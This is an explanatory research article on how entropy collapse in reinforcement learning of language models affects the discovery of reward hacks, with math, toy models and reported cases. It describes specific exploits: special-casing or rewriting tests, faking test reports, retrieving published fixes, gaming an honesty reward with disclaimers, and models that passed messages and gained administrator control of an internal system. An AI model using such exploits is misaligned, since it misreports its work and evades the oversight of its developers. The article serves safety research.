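# Entropy collapse and reward hacking: does lost exploration prevent exploits or entrench them?

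## What do policy entropy, entropy collapse and reward hacking mean?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt a task, scoring the attempts and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers apply it to large language models after the models have learned to imitate text. One well-known side effect is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task that the score was supposed to measure. Another is entropy collapse, a large fall in the variety of the model's outputs, usually early in training, after which repeated attempts at the same prompt are nearly alike. The two are connected because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model has produced, and a model with little variety left produces little new behaviour.

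The policy is the model being trained. For each prompt, it gives a probability to every possible response. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the policy makes a series of choices among tokens, each depending on the text so far. A rollout is one response, or one full attempt at a task, that the trainer samples from the policy. The verifier is the program or model that scores the rollout. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses an automatic verifier. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, learned this way from rules alone. The rules matched final answers or executed code, and also checked the format of the response.

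### One training step

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a widely used algorithm for RLVR. Suppose the prompt asks for a Python function, and the verifier is a test suite that gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The trainer samples a group of rollouts from the current policy, say eight, and runs the tests on each. Two pass. GRPO then turns each reward r into an advantage, which measures how much better that rollout did than its group:

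A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. Finally, the trainer updates the model's weights, which makes every token in a passing rollout somewhat more likely and every token in a failing one somewhat less likely. The size of the change depends on the advantage. The updated policy then generates the next group.

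A success gets a larger advantage when fewer rollouts in the group pass. If only one in eight passes, its advantage is +2.65. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so the group contributes nothing.

Sampling takes a lot of compute, so trainers often split one batch of rollouts into several parts and update the weights once per part. After the first update, the remaining rollouts come from a slightly outdated policy, which makes the later updates "off-policy". GRPO uses clipping to limit how far these updates move the policy. It divides each token's current probability by its probability at the time of sampling. Once that ratio rises above an upper bound, typically 1.2, a token with positive advantage stops contributing to the update. The same happens to a token with negative advantage once the ratio falls below a lower bound, typically 0.8.

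### Reward hacking

Suppose the function is meant to return the nth prime number, and the test suite checks only that the fifth prime is 11 and the tenth is 29. A program that returns 11 when n is 5 and 29 when n is 10 passes both tests without computing any primes. It still gets a reward of 1, and the formula for the advantage does not distinguish it from a program that computes primes.

Coding agents do write such programs. The taxonomy in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) includes an agent that reads the expected outputs from the file of test cases and special-cases its code to return them. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) defines hacking in a way that lets researchers count it. It separates the proxy reward, which the verifier gives during training, from the true reward, which records whether the model solved the problem.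 A rollout is a hack if its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0. In the paper's arithmetic puzzle, the model can edit the test file, so it can get the proxy reward by rewriting the test to return "True" whatever the answer.

Each such behaviour is an exploit. Its base rate is the share of rollouts that show it before reinforcement learning begins. Its exposure is the base rate times the share of those rollouts that the verifier accepts. If one rollout in 2,000 contains the exploit and the verifier accepts half of these, the exposure is one in 4,000, and a training step with 4,000 rollouts yields one rewarded exploit on average. Onset is the training step at which the exploit passes a stated share of rollouts. Studies choose different thresholds, so an onset step is hard to interpret without the threshold. Lock-in means that further training no longer moves the policy off an exploit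 it has adopted.

Some tasks offer many more exploits than others. Khalifa and colleagues point out that proxy and true reward nearly coincide in mathematics, where the verifier compares a final answer with the known one. Most research on entropy uses mathematics, so its results come largely from tasks with few exploits. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) chose verifiable mathematics and coding tasks to avoid reward hacking. Their measurements therefore describe how variety disappears when the policy is mostly learning the intended task.

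### Policy entropy

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. If the policy π, having written the text s, gives probability π(a|s) to each possible next token a, the entropy at that point is

H(s) = −Σ π(a|s) · ln π(a|s)

with the sum running over all tokens in the vocabulary. A 50/50 choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69. A 99/1 choice has an entropy of 0.056, and a certain choice has zero. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of options, which is easier to picture: 2 for the even choice and about 1.06 for the lopsided one. Policy entropy is the average of H(s) over the tokens of many rollouts.

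That average combines very uneven values. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined a small Qwen model, from Alibaba's open-weight family, on school mathematics. Before training, a single token held at least 90% of the probability at 78% of the positions in the model's responses. After 360 training steps, this was true at 92% of positions. Most tokens in a response are therefore nearly determined, and the variety comes from a minority of positions.

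On the whole, entropy is a fair measure of the variety a reader would notice in a model's responses. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, compared entropy with the share of distinct word sequences across a model's responses and found an average rank correlation of 0.88 over the course of training. But entropy is a poor guide to any one rare behaviour. An option with a probability of one in a thousand adds only 0.007 to the sum, so the average barely changes whether that option survives or disappears.

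### How early and how far entropy falls

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models from four families (Qwen2.5, Mistral, LLaMA and DeepSeek-Math), with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, without intervening to maintain entropy. In every run, entropy dropped sharply at the start and kept declining towards zero. Averaged over the 11 models, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the improvement in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800, a third of the way through training, the shares were 94% and 93%.

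Because the two curves moved together, Cui and colleagues could fit one to the other:

R = −a·e^H + b

R is the score on validation problems, H is the policy entropy, and a and b are constants fitted for each model and dataset. Under the law, the score reaches its maximum, b − a, when entropy falls to zero. The same drop in entropy raises the score more when entropy is higher. A fall from 0.6 to 0.3 raises it by 0.47a, and a fall from 0.3 to zero raises it by 0.35a. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted scores over the next 200 with an average error of about one percentage point. Changing the reinforcement learning algorithm did not change the fitted curve.

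This trade-off between entropy and skill is not universal. Cui and colleagues noted that other groups had seen different entropy patterns with other starting models or with off-policy data. Jin and colleagues later added a bonus that kept entropy near its starting value, and accuracy on competition mathematics kept rising and surpassed that of the run whose entropy collapsed. The early drop in entropy has been a much more consistent finding. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), entropy started near 0.25, dropped sharply within 50 steps and eventually fell almost to zero. In *ReToolSQL* (2026), where a Gemma 4 model learned to write database queries, it fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 in 40 steps.

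### Why rewarded training lowers entropy

The explanation that Cui and colleagues offer starts from logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. To a first approximation, an update changes the entropy at a given point by minus the covariance between each option's log-probability and the change in its logit. Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. In an idealised version of the algorithm (natural policy gradient), each logit moves in proportion to its option's advantage, which gives

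change in H(s) ≈ −η · Cov( ln π(a|s), A(s,a) )

where η is the size of the step and the covariance is over options drawn from the policy. In ordinary policy gradient the probability multiplies the advantage inside the covariance, and the intuition survives. Entropy drops when the options that were already likely have high advantage. It rises when unlikely options do.

A choice between two options with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.33. If the likely option has an advantage of +1 and the unlikely one −1, the covariance is about 0.40, and a step of size 0.1 lowers the entropy by roughly 0.04. Swapping the advantages raises the entropy by about the same amount.

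So entropy collapses only if the likely options are better most of the time, as they are for a competent model. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed positive throughout training and was larger on easy prompts, where the model's most likely answer is usually right. It was also heavily concentrated in a small share of tokens. In the first step of one run, the top 0.02% of tokens had an average covariance of 5.65, against 0.003 for all tokens.

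Sampling adds to the effect because likely responses appear in more rollouts and are therefore pushed up more often, even when a less likely response is just as correct. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) shows this with a toy policy that has three correct outputs among a larger set of wrong ones. Probability ends up on whichever correct output was most likely at the start. Experiments that separate rewards from penalties are consistent with this. Entropy finished at 0.015 when Jin and colleagues trained only on tokens with zero or positive advantage, and at 0.88 when they trained only on tokens with zero or negative advantage.

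The covariance formula explains entropy change better than it measures it. It assumes that every option in every context has its own adjustable logit, whereas a real network shares its weights among all of them. Cui and colleagues found that covariance and entropy loss followed similar curves over a training run. But in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the estimate with measured changes token by token and found a correlation of at most 0.05 on three models. Their own formula, which also accounts for clipping and for the entropy at each position, reached about 0.4. It keeps the same rule for whether entropy rises or falls. Under that rule, rewarding an unlikely choice raises entropy at first, which is the case that matters most for a rare exploit.

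### Which settings govern the fall

Some of the collapse comes from the clipping rule. The usual upper bound is 1.2 times a token's previous probability, so a token at 0.01 reaches it at 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching it. Clipping therefore limits increases for unlikely tokens that earned a reward, but not for likely ones. Park and colleagues isolated this effect by assigning rewards at random, so that there was nothing to learn. Entropy still fell under standard clipping in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models. With the upper bound removed, entropy rose under random rewards but still fell under true rewards, so the reward signal also contributes to the collapse. When Jin and colleagues raised the upper bound from 1.2 to 1.28, the final entropy rose from about 0.02 to 0.54.

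The number of updates per batch also affects entropy. With standard clipping, Jin and colleagues measured a final entropy of 0.118 with one update per batch, 0.023 with two and 0.018 with four. With the raised bound, entropy rose, and extra updates made it rise faster. Off-policy updates seem to amplify whichever trend is already there. Entropy can still collapse with a single update per batch. Xu and colleagues saw near-total collapse in that setting, although they used a higher learning rate for it. Clipping cannot explain their result, because with one update the policy has not changed since it generated the batch, so the ratio has not drifted.

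Entropy falls further when the training data is narrow. Jin and colleagues trained the same model on the full set of about 17,000 mathematics prompts and on subsets of it. Final entropy was 0.118 with the full set and between 0.02 and 0.03 with subsets of 616 prompts.

Ordinary settings thus commonly lead to entropy collapse, but trainers can avoid it. *STARE* (2026), for example, reports stable training for thousands of steps on models of up to 32 billion parameters while entropy was regulated towards a target.

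When entropy does collapse, reward hacking could become less common, because a policy that has stopped varying its rollouts never samples rare exploits, so training never rewards them. But it could instead become more common, because any exploit the policy samples early gains probability with each reward until the policy samples nothing else.

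## Why might early collapse keep a policy from ever finding a rare exploit?

GRPO and similar on-policy algorithms learn from rollouts generated by the current policy or a slightly older version of it. If an exploit never appears in those rollouts, the reward the verifier would have given it can't affect training.

### Turner's exploration argument

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reinforcement learning need not produce agents that pursue reward for its own sake. Textbook theorems guarantee that some algorithms end up with the highest-reward policy, but only if the algorithm takes every action into account, however remote. Turner gives the example of a person who would find a drug on the other side of the world extremely rewarding. Value iteration, an algorithm that passes the value of each state back to the states leading to it, would eventually send that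 person across the world to take the drug. Turner concludes that the theorems do not apply to real learners, which do not explore like this because an AI that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. Reward strengthens whatever the agent was doing when the reward arrived, so an agent that earns reward by putting away trash gets better at putting away trash and may never press the button that issues the reward.

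Turner agreed that an agent that presses the button by chance early in training would become more likely to press it again, and advised keeping the button out of reach until the agent can foresee the consequences. Developers can rarely do that with coding exploits, because a model that can write a function can also write one that special-cases the tests. Protection from such exploits therefore depends on the policy happening not to sample them.

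Turner's 2022 essay made claims only about pursuit of the reward signal itself. A follow-up, *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, distinguishes this from unintended ways of scoring well, such as hardcoding the answers to unit tests. The essay's reasoning about exploration also applies to hardcoding, but it is weaker for language models because, as Turner acknowledged in the follow-up, they already know a great deal when reinforcement learning begins, including what rewards are. They have also read plenty of code that cheats on tests, so many exploits start with a base rate above zero.

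### What *The Invisible Leash* proved and measured

*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) states the exploration argument as theorems about language models. It counts a response as correct if the verifier gives it a reward of 1, so a successful exploit would also count. The paper proves that if the starting model gives a correct response a probability of exactly zero, on-policy training keeps that probability at zero, because the response never appears in a rollout and so never contributes to an update. In practice this result rules out no responses, because language models give every token a probability above zero.

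A companion theorem replaces zero with a small threshold, ε. Its proof assumes that training never samples a correct response whose probability starts below ε. Such a response can then gain probability only when wrong responses lose it. Over K updates, the probability of a response T tokens long grows by a factor of at most e^(2ηTK), where η is the step size. For any fixed K and T, a small enough ε keeps the final probability negligible. But with η = 0.001 and K and T both 1,000, the bound is e^2000, so the theorem gives no usable figure for how rare an exploit must be. It also assumes, rather than shows, that the policy does not sample the response.

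Wu and colleagues drew thousands of responses per problem from models before and after RLVR, up to 8,192 for mathematics. If a solution does not appear in 8,192 samples, its probability is below about 0.00037 with 95% confidence. For ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small reasoning model with an unusually long training run, the samples included correct solutions to 2,388 problems both before and after training, 175 only before, and 48 only after. Losses outnumbered gains in all seven trained models. Chance could explain some individual losses near the detection limit, but it would produce about as many gains.

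*Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports similar narrowing on hard problems. The experiment used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B on 500 mathematics problems that it solved about 2% of the time. Scores improved early on. But by the end, the model was less likely to solve a problem in several attempts than it had been before training, because its few successes came from a handful of problems and training had concentrated on those.

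Both studies tracked honest solutions. The solution to a mathematics problem earns reward only on that problem, but an exploit such as rewriting the test file can work on every coding task that allows it. Every rollout in every batch is then another chance to find the exploit. The 48 gains also show that training can produce behaviour that never appeared in thousands of samples from the starting model.

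### The chance of never sampling the exploit

Let p_t be the probability that a rollout at step t contains the exploit, and N the number of rollouts per step. The expected number of discoveries over a run is the sum of N·p_t over all steps. If the rollouts are independent and p_t is small, the chance of no discovery at all is

P(never sampled) = Π (1 − p_t)^N ≈ exp(−Σ N·p_t)

Suppose each training step samples N = 256 rollouts and the exploit starts at p = 0.00001, or one rollout in 100,000. If p stays constant, the policy samples the exploit an average of 2.56 times in 1,000 steps, and the chance of never sampling it is about 8%. If p halves every 50 steps, the average drops to 0.19 and the chance of never sampling it rises to about 83%.

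A longer run makes much more difference when p is constant. Another 1,000 steps then cut the chance that the policy misses the exploit from 8% to 0.6%. When p keeps halving, the extra steps change almost nothing, because three quarters of the expected discoveries come in the first 100 steps, so a policy that does not find the exploit early will probably never find it. This is the strongest form of the argument for early collapse, and it depends on the sum of N·p_t levelling off at a small value.

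Training is even less likely to reward an exploit that works only some of the time. If the verifier accepts half the rollouts that contain it, the chance that training never rewards it is 28% with constant p and 91% with p halving.

Rollouts can stop changing early. In *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models learned to find paths through mazes written as text. Under standard methods that maximise average reward, entropy collapsed within a few hundred steps, and the paths stayed about as long as at the start. This supports the idea of an early window for discovery, but it does not show that the probability of a particular rare behaviour halves every 50 steps.

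### Why an exploit that pays more can become rarer

It may seem that p_t should rise whenever the exploit earns more than honest work. A policy with three actions shows why it can fall instead. Honest work earns 0.8 on average because it sometimes fails, the exploit always earns 1.0, and giving up earns 0. Each action has a logit, and the softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to each one and dividing by the total. The average update to the logit of action i is

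change in logit = η · π_i · (r_i − mean reward)

where π_i is the action's probability, r_i its reward and η the step size. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, analysed the same rule. Suppose the policy already chooses honest work 95% of the time, so that the mean reward is 0.761. One step with η = 1 (a unit step) has these effects:

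| | Honest work | Exploit | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.95 | 0.001 | 0.049 |
| Reward | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Reward minus mean | +0.039 | +0.239 | −0.761 |
| Change in logit | +0.0371 | +0.0002 | −0.0373 |
| Change in log-probability | +0.004 | −0.033 | −0.071 |

The exploit has the largest advantage, but the update rule multiplies it by the exploit's probability, which is only 0.001. Honest work has a small advantage but appears in nearly every rollout, so its logit rises about 155 times as much. Because the probabilities must sum to one, honest work's gain shrinks the exploit's probability by about 3%, even though the exploit's logit also rose.

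Sampling the exploit once does not reverse this. If one rollout in a batch of 256 contains it, its logit rises by about 0.0009 on that step, far less than the 0.033 needed to keep pace. In GRPO, the exploit might not be reinforced at all, because a group contributes nothing to the update if every other rollout in it passes honestly.

This result depends on the policy already being good at the task. In this model, a very rare exploit loses probability when honest work is more likely than failure and gains probability when failure is more likely. With honest work and the exploit both at 0.001 and failure at 0.998, the exploit's log-probability rises by about 0.003 per unit step. The exploit gains because training shifts probability away from failure, and no honest solution is likely enough yet to receive all of it.

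*BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) derives a related rule for tokens that do not appear in a batch. The update lowers the probability of these tokens when the batch's rewards outweigh its penalties, and raises it when the penalties outweigh the rewards. Early collapse should therefore protect best against exploits on tasks that the policy mostly solves, which are also the tasks where Cui and colleagues found the strongest pressure towards lower entropy. It should protect least on hard tasks, where an exploit would be most useful to the policy.

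### Whether more training undoes the protection

The downward pressure on the exploit's probability weakens as failures become rarer. Solving the three-action model forward in time shows that, while the exploit is rare, its probability falls roughly in proportion to the square root of the probability of failure. After about 1,300 unit steps, the probability of failure has dropped a hundredfold, from 0.049 to 0.00049, but the probability of the exploit has dropped only tenfold, from 0.001 to 0.0001.

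This decline is much slower than halving every 50 steps. If the exploit starts with probability 0.00001 and honest work with probability 0.95, and the policy generates 256 rollouts per unit step, the chance of never sampling the exploit is about 59% after 1,000 steps and 17% after 10,000. The expected number of times the policy samples the exploit, which is the sum of N·p_t, keeps growing instead of levelling off, so in this model collapse delays discovery but does not rule it out.

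The exploit's probability eventually recovers if training continues unchanged. Mei and colleagues proved that this update always converges to the highest-reward action when it uses the exact average gradient. For three actions, they also found the threshold after which that action's probability can only rise. With the rewards above, the exploit reaches this threshold when it is twice as likely as failure.

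Geodesic, an alignment research group, applied this to hacking in a July 2026 toy model with the same rewards as above, 0.8 for a faithful solution and 1.0 for a hack. When the two started equally likely, the policy learned the hack. When the hack started much less likely, the policy learned the faithful solution first, then moved to the hack with enough further training. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas et al., 2026) analyses such models, in which a policy mixes several fixed behaviours and learns only how much weight to give each. It proves that under continuous gradient ascent, the weight on every behaviour with less than the maximum reward goes to zero.

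These proofs put no practical limit on the wait. In the three-action example, the exploit's probability falls to about 0.00004 after some 40,000 unit steps, and the exploit takes over after roughly 160,000. The wait grows with the inverse square of the starting probability, so an exploit that starts out 100 times less likely takes about 10,000 times as long. Mei and colleagues found a shorter delay in simulations with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. When the best action started at 5% and the second-best at 1%, the policy was close to optimal within 100 iterations. When they swapped those probabilities, the policy went to the second-best action first and needed more than 7,000 iterations to leave it. A training run of a few thousand steps could easily end during such a delay.

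Real training also works from samples rather than exact averages, which can make a policy more or less likely to find the hack. In Geodesic's simulations with small batches and large steps, some policies that would have learned the faithful solution under exact updates sampled the hack early and learned it instead. Sampling can also leave a policy permanently on a lower-reward action. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) studied three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, where the best action started with a probability of about 0.6%. Some of their runs settled on the 0.7 action for good. They proved that this can happen in a simpler case with two actions, using the same reasoning as the discovery calculation. The better action's probability can fall so fast that the chance of never sampling it again stays above zero.

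Chung and colleagues' result does not transfer directly to GRPO. They used natural policy gradient, which divides each update by the action's probability and so reacts strongly to single samples. Whether runs got stuck also depended on the baseline, the number that the algorithm subtracts from each reward. Low baselines caused runs to get stuck because almost any sampled action then looked better than expected. When the baseline was the policy's average reward, which is close to what GRPO subtracts, all the runs they plotted reached the best action, though sometimes slowly. They also proved that the policy converges to the best action if the algorithm keeps sampling every action often enough. If that action is an exploit, deliberate exploration would remove whatever protection incomplete exploration had provided.

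All of these models are very small. Geodesic cautions that its own, with three actions and a single task, does not prove that language models behave the same way. In a real network, training on one prompt also changes behaviour on others, so an exploit that becomes more common on hard tasks could spread to tasks where honest work would otherwise have replaced it. The honest reward may also rise above 0.8 as the policy becomes more skilled, which would shrink the exploit's advantage and the pressure to switch to it.

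### Low average entropy does not mean a low chance of the exploit

Researchers usually report policy entropy rather than p_t, but a single rare option barely changes entropy. Suppose a response has 1,000 tokens and the policy chooses at one of them whether to edit the test file. If it edits the file with a probability of one in a thousand, that choice adds only 0.000008 nats to the average per-token entropy. At one in a million, it adds even less. With 256 rollouts per step, a run would sample the exploit about every four steps in the first case and about every 4,000 in the second, yet the difference would be invisible on an entropy chart.

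In the three-action example, entropy drops by 97% over the first 1,300 unit steps, from 0.20 to 0.005, mostly because failures disappear. The exploit's probability drops by 90% over the same period. Honest work's growing share causes both declines, so the fall in entropy does not itself make the exploit rare.

The variety of a model's final answers can fall even as its token entropy rises. Wu and colleagues sampled 32 responses per problem and measured the entropy of both the tokens and the final answers. In a ProRL model, token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 during training while answer entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66. In DAPO-32B, a larger model, token entropy rose from 0.18 to 0.29 and answer entropy fell from 1.61 to 0.61. A policy may therefore have stopped exploring while its token entropy still looks healthy, or may keep producing an exploit at a steady rate after its token entropy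 has collapsed. To tell whether a policy can still find an exploit, researchers have to count how often the exploit appears in a large number of rollouts.

### Larger batches offset a small probability

The chance of discovery depends on the number of rollouts per step (N) multiplied by the chance that a single rollout contains the exploit (p), so more rollouts make up for a rarer exploit. If p starts at 0.00001 and halves every 50 steps, raising N from 256 to 4,096 cuts the chance of never sampling the exploit from 83% to about 5%.

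How much this matters depends on whether the exploit works on many prompts. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) argues that adding rollouts is a poor way to find rare correct responses, because they remain unlikely to appear even in large samples. This is true of a response that works on only one prompt. If each rollout has a 0.00001 chance of producing it, 512 rollouts of that prompt will miss it 99.5% of the time. An exploit that works on every prompt is more likely to be found, because it can appear in any rollout in the batch and modern batches are large.

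Liu and colleagues took a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had stopped improving after 3,000 training steps and continued its training in two ways. With 16 rollouts per prompt, its mathematics score rose from 61.69 to 62.02 over 535 more steps and 10.4 million rollouts. With 512 per prompt, it reached 63.03 over 191 steps and 20 million rollouts. The gains are small, but they suggest that too little sampling caused some of the plateau. Liu and colleagues were trying to improve reasoning, but the extra sampling would also find more exploits on tasks that have them. Training with 512 rollouts per prompt generated about 105,000 rollouts per step. Suppose an exploit works on every prompt and its probability halves every 50 steps. At that sampling rate, it would have an even chance of staying undiscovered through all 191 steps only if its initial probability were about one in ten million.

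## Which exploits did the training of reasoning models find anyway?

Since early 2025, developers and outside evaluators have repeatedly reported reward hacking in large reasoning models. Most of the exploits are ordinary programming techniques, such as returning the value that a test expects or looking up a published bug fix. A competent coding model can do these things before reinforcement learning begins, so these reports show that training finds common exploits. They provide much less evidence about rare ones, and developers have seldom published policy entropy with their reports.

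Reward hacking is older than language models. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes cases that DeepMind researchers described in 2020. A simulated boat circled to collect power-ups instead of finishing its race, and a simulated claw hovered in front of a ball so that it looked to a human observer as if it had grabbed the ball. Those simple systems found exploits more or less by accident. Language models already have knowledge of code and tests when they are trained to reason, so the older cases are a poor guide to how often a reasoning model samples an exploit.

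### Hacking in the models of 2025

In its February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic reported that reward hacking during reinforcement learning had led the model to special-case tests. Usually the model returned the expected values instead of writing a general solution, and sometimes it changed the tests to match its code's output. It typically did this only after several honest attempts had failed. The report describes the trained model and doesn't cover when the policy first earned reward this way. Still, the behavior fits the three-action example, in which a rare exploit becomes more likely where honest work is unlikely to succeed. The exploit is also easy to discover, because a special case can be a single conditional statement.

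User testing missed the behaviour, which was infrequent in normal use, but automated classifiers found it in training transcripts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the company detected the model's tendency to hack only late in training. The hacking may have started much earlier, so the date of detection doesn't establish whether the policy found the exploit before or after its entropy fell.

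In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described hacks that a frontier reasoning model found during training. For each task, the model had to edit a partly written code repository until all the unit tests passed. In one attempt, according to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, the model hit an error in a software library and replaced the library with a dummy version, then deleted or replaced 19 other files until every test passed. Rogero reproduces excerpts of the model's reasoning in which it considers making a checking function return "true" whatever its input.

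In these excerpts, the model finds the exploit by reasoning about how the tests work. This makes it harder to calculate the chance of discovery from a small probability per rollout, because a model that reasons about the verifier can search for an exploit within a single rollout, especially after honest attempts fail. Each step of the search may be a likely continuation of the one before, so low token entropy does not necessarily prevent it.

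METR, which evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's o3 before its release and found attempts at reward hacking in 1% to 2% of all task attempts, according to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*. In one case, o3 was asked to speed up a calculation and copied the reference program's answer instead of computing its own. A test from METR's June 2025 report, which Rogero reproduces, found hacking in 80% of attempts under the original prompt. Asking the model not to cheat left the rate at 80%, and asking it to use only methods the task's designer likely intended produced a rate of 95%.

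METR's figures come from trained models, so they don't show how training found the exploits. They do show that a later training run starting from such a model would need little exploration to find them. At a base rate of 1%, a batch of 25,000 rollouts would contain about 250 exploit attempts. Some 2026 models have much higher rates. Rogero cites a June 2026 study by the software company Cursor, in which an auditor model judged that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful bug fixes on one benchmark used a known solution that Opus had retrieved.

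### Exploits in agent training in 2026

Developers now train many models as agents, which use tools over dozens of turns. A common task is to repair a real bug in an open-source project. The project's maintainers have usually published a fix already, so an agent can pass the tests by finding that fix instead of working out its own.

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes this kind of hacking in a model from Alibaba. The developers had removed the most obvious leaks from each repository's history, but in later stages of reinforcement learning the agent learned to recover the fixes with ordinary version-control and download commands. The developers then blocked tool calls that combined a repository link with a network command, which stopped the hacking as far as they could tell from manual inspection.

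Such late hacking counts against a general rule that a policy which misses an exploit early will never find it. The Qwen developers link the new hacks to the model's growing capability. An agent that tries to retrieve a fix and fails gets no reward, so as its skill improves, rewarded hacks can become more common even if it attempts them at the same rate. Longer rollouts may also have helped. In the run with the blocker, the average number of turns grew from 50 to 130. If every turn carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying an exploit, this growth would raise the chance per rollout from 0.5% to 1.3%. The developers gave no entropy measurements with their account, so it is unclear whether the policy had collapsed before the new hacks appeared.

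Similar exploits can also appear early. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models in early training and evaluation experiments retrieved fixes from version history or copied working code that the developers had accidentally left in the environment. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists related shortcuts in software tasks, including searching the web for an exact error message, editing test settings and changing expected outputs. Human programmers do all of these things for legitimate reasons, so a model has seen many examples of them and can find such an exploit mostly by trying a familiar action where it happens to be rewarded.

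Anthropic's 2026 account covers a wider range of tasks. In February, the company rolled back three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of hacking. The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic attributes this to generalisation from environments whose prompts did mention one. The model also gamed a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Writing comments and adding caveats are common behaviours, so neither hack required much exploration. The notes also show that a policy can carry a habit from environments that reward it into others without rediscovering it in each.

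By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating training environments faster than it could check them. In August, it wrote that hacks and misconfigurations had started "outpacing our ability to filter or fix them." It froze changes to its production environments for about a month from April and flagged more than 10% of those environments. That figure includes broken tasks and misconfigurations as well as hackable rewards, so it doesn't show how common hacks were. Human reviewers had also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training for longer. In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

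The most elaborate case comes from OpenAI, whose models, according to Rogero, exploited an internal software management system for more than two months, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the activity caused a crash in early July 2026. It closed the vulnerabilities and continued training, but within days the models found another way to communicate through the same system. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both pointed to their reinforcement learning environments as a source of their agents' problems.

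This exploit took many steps and was far from a standard programming trick, so it is the best evidence here that large-scale training can reach unusual exploits. But the account doesn't report how often the models tried such exploits at the start of training, how many rollouts it took to find this one or how much entropy the policy had. Without those figures, it's unclear whether training found the exploit even though the models very rarely tried anything like it, or whether capable agents tried such exploits often.

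### Teaching the model about the exploit

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on models that learned to hack the company's production coding environments. The researchers told the models about the exploits to induce hacking, because they wanted to study what else a model learns when it hacks. Rogero notes that the models became more prone to deception and sabotage.

In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom reproduced the design with open models at the UK AI Security Institute, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used competitive programming problems in an environment that allowed the same three exploits as the original: making every comparison come out equal, ending the program before the tests run, and rewriting the test report.

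The models could learn about these exploits in two ways. In the prompted setting, the system prompt described the exploits and told the model not to use them. In the document setting, the prompt did not mention them. Instead, the researchers first trained the model on about 70,000 synthetic articles, papers and blog posts that described the exploits. A misconfiguration also produced runs with both sources of information. The four models came from two families, Olmo 3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS:

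| Source of information | Olmo (7B and 32B) | GPT-OSS (20b and 120b) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Learned to hack in most runs | Learned to hack in most runs |
| Documents | Learned to hack | Did not learn to hack |
| Both | Learned to hack | Learned to hack |

In the document setting, Golechha and colleagues ran each model with two random seeds, and both gave the same result for every model, so the split between the families is unlikely to be due to chance. Other results varied more. In one run in the prompted setting, a 32B Olmo model learned to hack and then stopped. In several long runs, reward fell almost to zero before the model learned to hack again, a pattern the researchers could not explain.

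Models that knew about an exploit rarely used it without encouragement. After training on the synthetic documents, they mentioned the specific exploits in 25% to 30% of their answers to general questions about reward hacking, compared with 0% to 7% for the original models, but they almost never used the exploits in coding tasks unless the prompt encouraged them. The original models never used them when the prompt did not describe them. Discovery was therefore a bottleneck for these three exploits. The documents raised the base rate of use from undetectable to very small, which was enough for Olmo but not for GPT-OSS.

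Discovery may have been a bottleneck at Anthropic too. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov, 2026) says the company reportedly found it very hard to get Claude to find hacks without documents or prompts. The use of synthetic documents is weaker evidence of this by itself, because they also simulate descriptions of reward hacking getting into a model's ordinary training data, which could easily happen.

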